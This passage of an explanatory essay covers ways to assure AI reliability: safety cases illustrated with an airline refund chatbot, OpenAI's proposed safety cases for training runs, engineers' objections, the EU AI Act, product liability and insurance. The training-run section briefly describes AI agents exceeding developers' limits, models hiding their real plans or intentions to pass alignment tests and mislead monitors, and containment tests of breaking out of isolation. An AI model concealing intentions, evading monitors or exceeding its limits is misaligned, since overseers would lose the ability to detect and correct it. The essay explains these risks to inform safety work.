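The 20 errors could also have a common cause. If the data contain no cases of two power stations failing together, an honest predictor may underestimate the danger every time. The theorem isn't meant to rule this out, because it compares the predictor with the best conclusions anyone could draw from the available data and a set of starting assumptions, not with the truth. In the grid calculation, it addresses the risk that the predictor has hidden goals, but not the risk that the data omit something important. Bengio and colleagues also leave deliberate misuse out of scope, and their result doesn't show that an agent built around the predictor would be safe.

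In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* described the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and proposed experiments to test those assumptions. The theorem's assumptions are harder to check than those in the battery example because they concern how training selects among an enormous number of possible predictors. The paper also specifies what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished method for doing it. LawZero has shown how training a predictor in this way might guarantee that it has no hidden goals, but not that the predictor would be accurate enough to protect a power grid.

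## Safety cases and European law: accepting a remaining risk

When nobody can prove that a system will work, regulators and companies often accept a reasoned argument, called a safety case, that the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI wants to require a safety case before it continues training its most advanced models, but it concedes that it is hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the law doesn't set a permitted failure rate. Liability law and insurance determine who pays after a failure, which gives developers a reason to prevent failures but doesn't show that a system will work.

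### A safety case for the refund chatbot

A safety case starts from a top claim about a system in a particular use. The airline might claim that over the next six months, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its chatbot's refund replies will be wrong. It can't observe this in advance, so it divides the claim into sub-claims that it can support with evidence now, and explains why the top claim follows from them.

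Reviewers then look for reasons why each step might be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes an active search for defeaters as a way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence for what one already believes. A small safety case for the chatbot, with one doubt recorded against each sub-claim, might look like this:

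| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graders' copy of the fare rules is correct | Two employees compared it with the website | Both may have overlooked the same exception | 98% |
| On questions like those in the test, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies are wrong | Staff graded 3,000 random replies and found no errors | The graders may have missed some errors | 96% |
| Customers will keep asking similar questions | The mix of questions barely changed last year | A storm could bring many unusual questions | 90% |
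| The chatbot will stay the same | The supplier has agreed to announce changes | The supplier may make a change that it considers too small to announce | 95% |

The last column shows how strongly the airline believes each sub-claim, expressed as a probability. These figures are judgements, unlike the confidence level of a statistical test.

The argument works only if all four sub-claims hold. If the doubts about them are unrelated, the airline can multiply its confidence in each. This gives 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 80% confidence in all four together, even though it is at least 90% sure of each one. If the doubts might be related, the airline can instead add them up, which gives 2 + 4 + 10 + 5, or 21%. Its confidence is then at least 79%, however the doubts are connected. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) includes both methods in its proposed framework for making safety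 cases more rigorous.

The 80% is how far the airline should trust its top claim, not the chatbot's success rate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of figure to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong 1 time in 20. In this comparison, the airline's top claim is the forecast. If a sub-claim turns out to be false, the chatbot may still do well, but the airline has lost its reason for expecting that.

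Longer arguments require even more confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case for the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect that to be very hard, especially for components that involve predictions. In a full safety case with 50 components, 99.3% confidence in each would give about 70% confidence overall.

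### Ways to raise the confidence

The airline should start with its largest doubt, which is about unusual questions. It could have staff take over from the chatbot whenever cancellations rise above normal. If that raised its confidence in the third sub-claim from 90% to 98%, its overall confidence would rise from 80% to 88%. But customers would lose the chatbot on the days when the airline's phone lines are busiest.

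It could also make a weaker top claim, such as that fewer than 1 in 100 replies will be wrong. A chatbot that got 1 in 100 replies wrong would almost never give 3,000 correct replies in a row, so the test would leave hardly any doubt about the second sub-claim, apart from the possibility that the graders made mistakes. Unusual questions would also have to make the chatbot much worse before the top claim became false. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a choice between a strong claim with lower confidence and a weaker one with higher confidence.

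A second argument for the same top claim could also raise the airline's confidence. The airline might add a program that checks each reply against written rules, and be 80% confident in an argument based on that program. If the two arguments failed independently, there would be a 4% chance that both would fail, so the airline could be 96% confident in its claim. But both arguments rely on the same copy of the fare rules, and a storm could bring questions that confuse both the chatbot and the program. If the arguments share those two doubts, the airline's confidence rises only to about 87%.

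All these results depend on the figures in the table, and two reviewers could easily choose different ones. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates reproducible with a version of the Delphi method in which language models, rather than human experts, give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise. This can make an estimate easier to repeat but not necessarily more accurate, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same problem. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers bring in outsiders to look for flaws in the safety case. They found credible numbers hard to obtain but thought that trying to estimate them improves a safety case, as it did here by showing which doubt to address first.

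### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had exceeded the limits set by their developers. It proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model, one of the most advanced. During such a run, a grader rewards the model for completing tasks. Companies have usually focused their safety reviews on the decision to release a model, but an agent that can use tools may do harm during training.

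According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should check training tasks for loopholes and make sure graders penalise a model for exploiting them. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the rate passes a threshold. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide its real plans, and people would lose a way to detect them.

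For containment, developers should have versions of the model from the current run try to break out of the isolated environment, and then fix any weaknesses this reveals. For monitoring, a live system should detect nearly all harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should also store records of the agents' actions that nobody can edit later.

These measures could support the claim that continuing a run poses no unacceptable risk. The risk calculation differs from the airline's because any one of the three layers might prevent harm on its own. But like two chatbots that check each other, the layers may share a weakness. A model that has learned to conceal its intentions could pass the alignment tests and mislead the monitors. A safety case for training would therefore need evidence about how the layers fail together, which is harder to collect than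 evidence about each one.

Many of the items are also practices rather than measurements. Records that can't be altered help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they don't show how likely the next one is. A developer could follow every guideline and still not know whether the chance of serious harm from a run is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make rigorous because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. An aircraft's properties stay roughly the same from flight to flight, but training is meant to change the model, so evidence about the model at the start of a run may not apply at the end. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company would need further arguments before its staff or customers could use the model.

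OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company acknowledges that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on containment during research. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is a weaker check than review by an outside regulator that could refuse approval.

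The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. That seems fair, because the guidelines would make a company write down its reasons for continuing, and it might then notice that some are weak.

OpenAI has since suggested extending this idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. Companies would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's published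 perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### Objections from safety engineers

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply their long experience with the safety of systems such as flight controls to AI companies' safety frameworks. They begin by asking what the system is and how good it has to be. An AI company might answer that the system is its model, but an airline that uses the model to answer customers also has to count its staff, payment software and customers, because they affect whether a wrong reply costs anyone money.

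*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, which Bloomfield and Rushby first published in 2024, holds that testing alone can't justify very high confidence. Engineers of critical systems therefore also need to understand thoroughly how each critical component works, which the report says people consider infeasible for machine learning. A safety case can't replace the missing understanding, because any sub-claim that depends on it will carry a large doubt. A third paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), criticises the shift of attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". On this view, the airline should put most of its effort into payment gates and trained staff, and rely on the chatbot as little as possible.

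Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that AI researchers confuse safety with the reliability of models. Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Aviation uses weather predictions that are often wrong, but flights remain safe because pilots update the predictions with live measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system is more dangerous when it is accurate if the people using it want to persecute someone.

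Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because people can judge safety only for a system in its context, and a general-purpose model has no particular context. This is a good objection to a safety case meant to cover everything people might do with a chatbot. It doesn't rule out a safety case for refund advice, even if the airline builds its service on a general-purpose model. For many critical uses, however, Dobbe thinks a simpler system that engineers can analyse is the more logical choice.

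### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Defenders of safety cases reply that other dangerous industries also rely on arguments to justify safety. *Trusta* (2023) lists safety cases for aircraft, satellites, self-driving cars, nuclear power stations and weapons. Nobody has proved that a reactor will never release radiation, and no airline has tested an aircraft for the billion hours needed to check its permitted failure rate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should at least be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk.

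This is a good reply to anyone who rejects safety cases for lack of a proof. But Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

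Safety cases have also failed in aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company that has already announced a release date may be tempted to treat its safety case the same way, so it matters who looks for the defeaters and whether they can stop the project.

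### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 turns some of this reasoning into law. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The refund chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the airline would mainly have to tell customers they are talking to a machine. If the airline used AI to rank applicants for cabin crew jobs, that system would be high-risk.

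Under Article 15, such a system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. The article does not define "appropriate" by a number, and a single number would hardly suit both a system that ranks applicants and one that controls part of a power grid.

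Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks as far as is technically feasible and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand. It must then judge that the residual risk, which remains after all protective measures, is acceptable. The provider must therefore supply much of what a safety case contains, namely a requirement, evidence and a judgement about the remaining risk, but it doesn't have to prove that the system will never fail.

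Someone still has to decide what counts as an accurate ranking of job applicants. If the provider measures how often the system agrees with past recruiters, a system that copies their prejudices will score well. Article 15 alone would not prevent this, but Article 9 requires the provider to consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. Authorities can check its documents later, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

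These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

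One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to work out what the Act's general terms mean in practice. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows an approved standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The committees missed their original deadline in 2025, and the first draft to reach public consultation, in October of that year, covered quality management rather than accuracy or robustness. Dobbe expects technical product standards to be insufficient in any case, because safety depends on how people use a system. He also cites concerns that the technology industry dominates the committees.

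The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with large-scale cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the code.

### Liability for defective products

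A company can comply with the AI Act and still have to pay someone whom its system injures. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law.

Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to set the dose and injures a patient by giving too much. Under European product liability law, the patient must show that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One bad outcome doesn't prove a defect, so some risk is allowed to remain under this law too.

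A patient could find it very hard to prove a defect in a neural network, which would favour the manufacturer. The directive therefore allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or its link to the injury is likely.

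However, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence should rarely work for a common kind of failure, even if the manufacturer argues, as pessimists do, that nobody can predict how a neural network will behave. Developers already know that language models make false statements, though they can't predict which ones. The defence might work better for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before.

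The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money after the Air Canada chatbot misled him. A European traveller in his position would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

### Warranties and exclusions

A supplier can also offer a performance warranty, which is a promise to pay if its AI performs badly. The supplier of the refund chatbot, for example, might agree to compensate the airline if fewer than 99% of replies in a random monthly sample of 1,000 are correct. An insurer can then cover those payments. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered this kind of cover since 2018, and the Canadian firm Armilla began selling AI cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025.

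Such a warranty specifies nearly everything that a guarantee of reliability needs: a property, a test, a threshold and someone who pays. But the payment goes to the airline, not to the customer who received the wrong advice. A month with 995 correct replies in the sample meets the threshold, and the customers who received the other five still need another way to recover their money.

The first wrong reply breaks a promise that a chatbot will never be wrong, but a supplier that promises to compensate customers for wrong replies can keep its promise however often the chatbot fails, as long as it has the money. If 1 customer in 1,000 gets wrong advice and loses as much as Moffatt received in damages, compensation averages about 65 cents per conversation, so the supplier can budget about $65,000 a year for 100,000 conversations. It needs an estimate of the failure rate to set its price, but no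 proof that any particular reply is correct.

Insurance is much harder to price when many failures can happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. It will pay an average of $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than $20 million in a year. But if all the companies use the same model and fail together when a bad update arrives, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it.

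This helps explain why some insurers exclude AI while others sell cover for it. Verisk writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. Since January 2026, it has offered them optional exclusions for losses from generative AI under general liability policies. A business may therefore have to buy separate cover for a risk it assumed its existing policy included. Insurers that exclude these losses find them hard to price or too likely to occur together, which does not necessarily mean that AI systems fail often.

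*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, but adds that this doesn't solve the problem of preventing the next incident. Liability works best when victims notice the harm, can trace it to the system and can recover what they lost. Harm from bad refund advice usually meets these conditions. But compensation can't restore a life, and no company or insurer can pay more than it owns. The decision to use a system that could cause such harm has to rest on evidence that the harm is sufficiently unlikely, whatever the supplier promises to pay.
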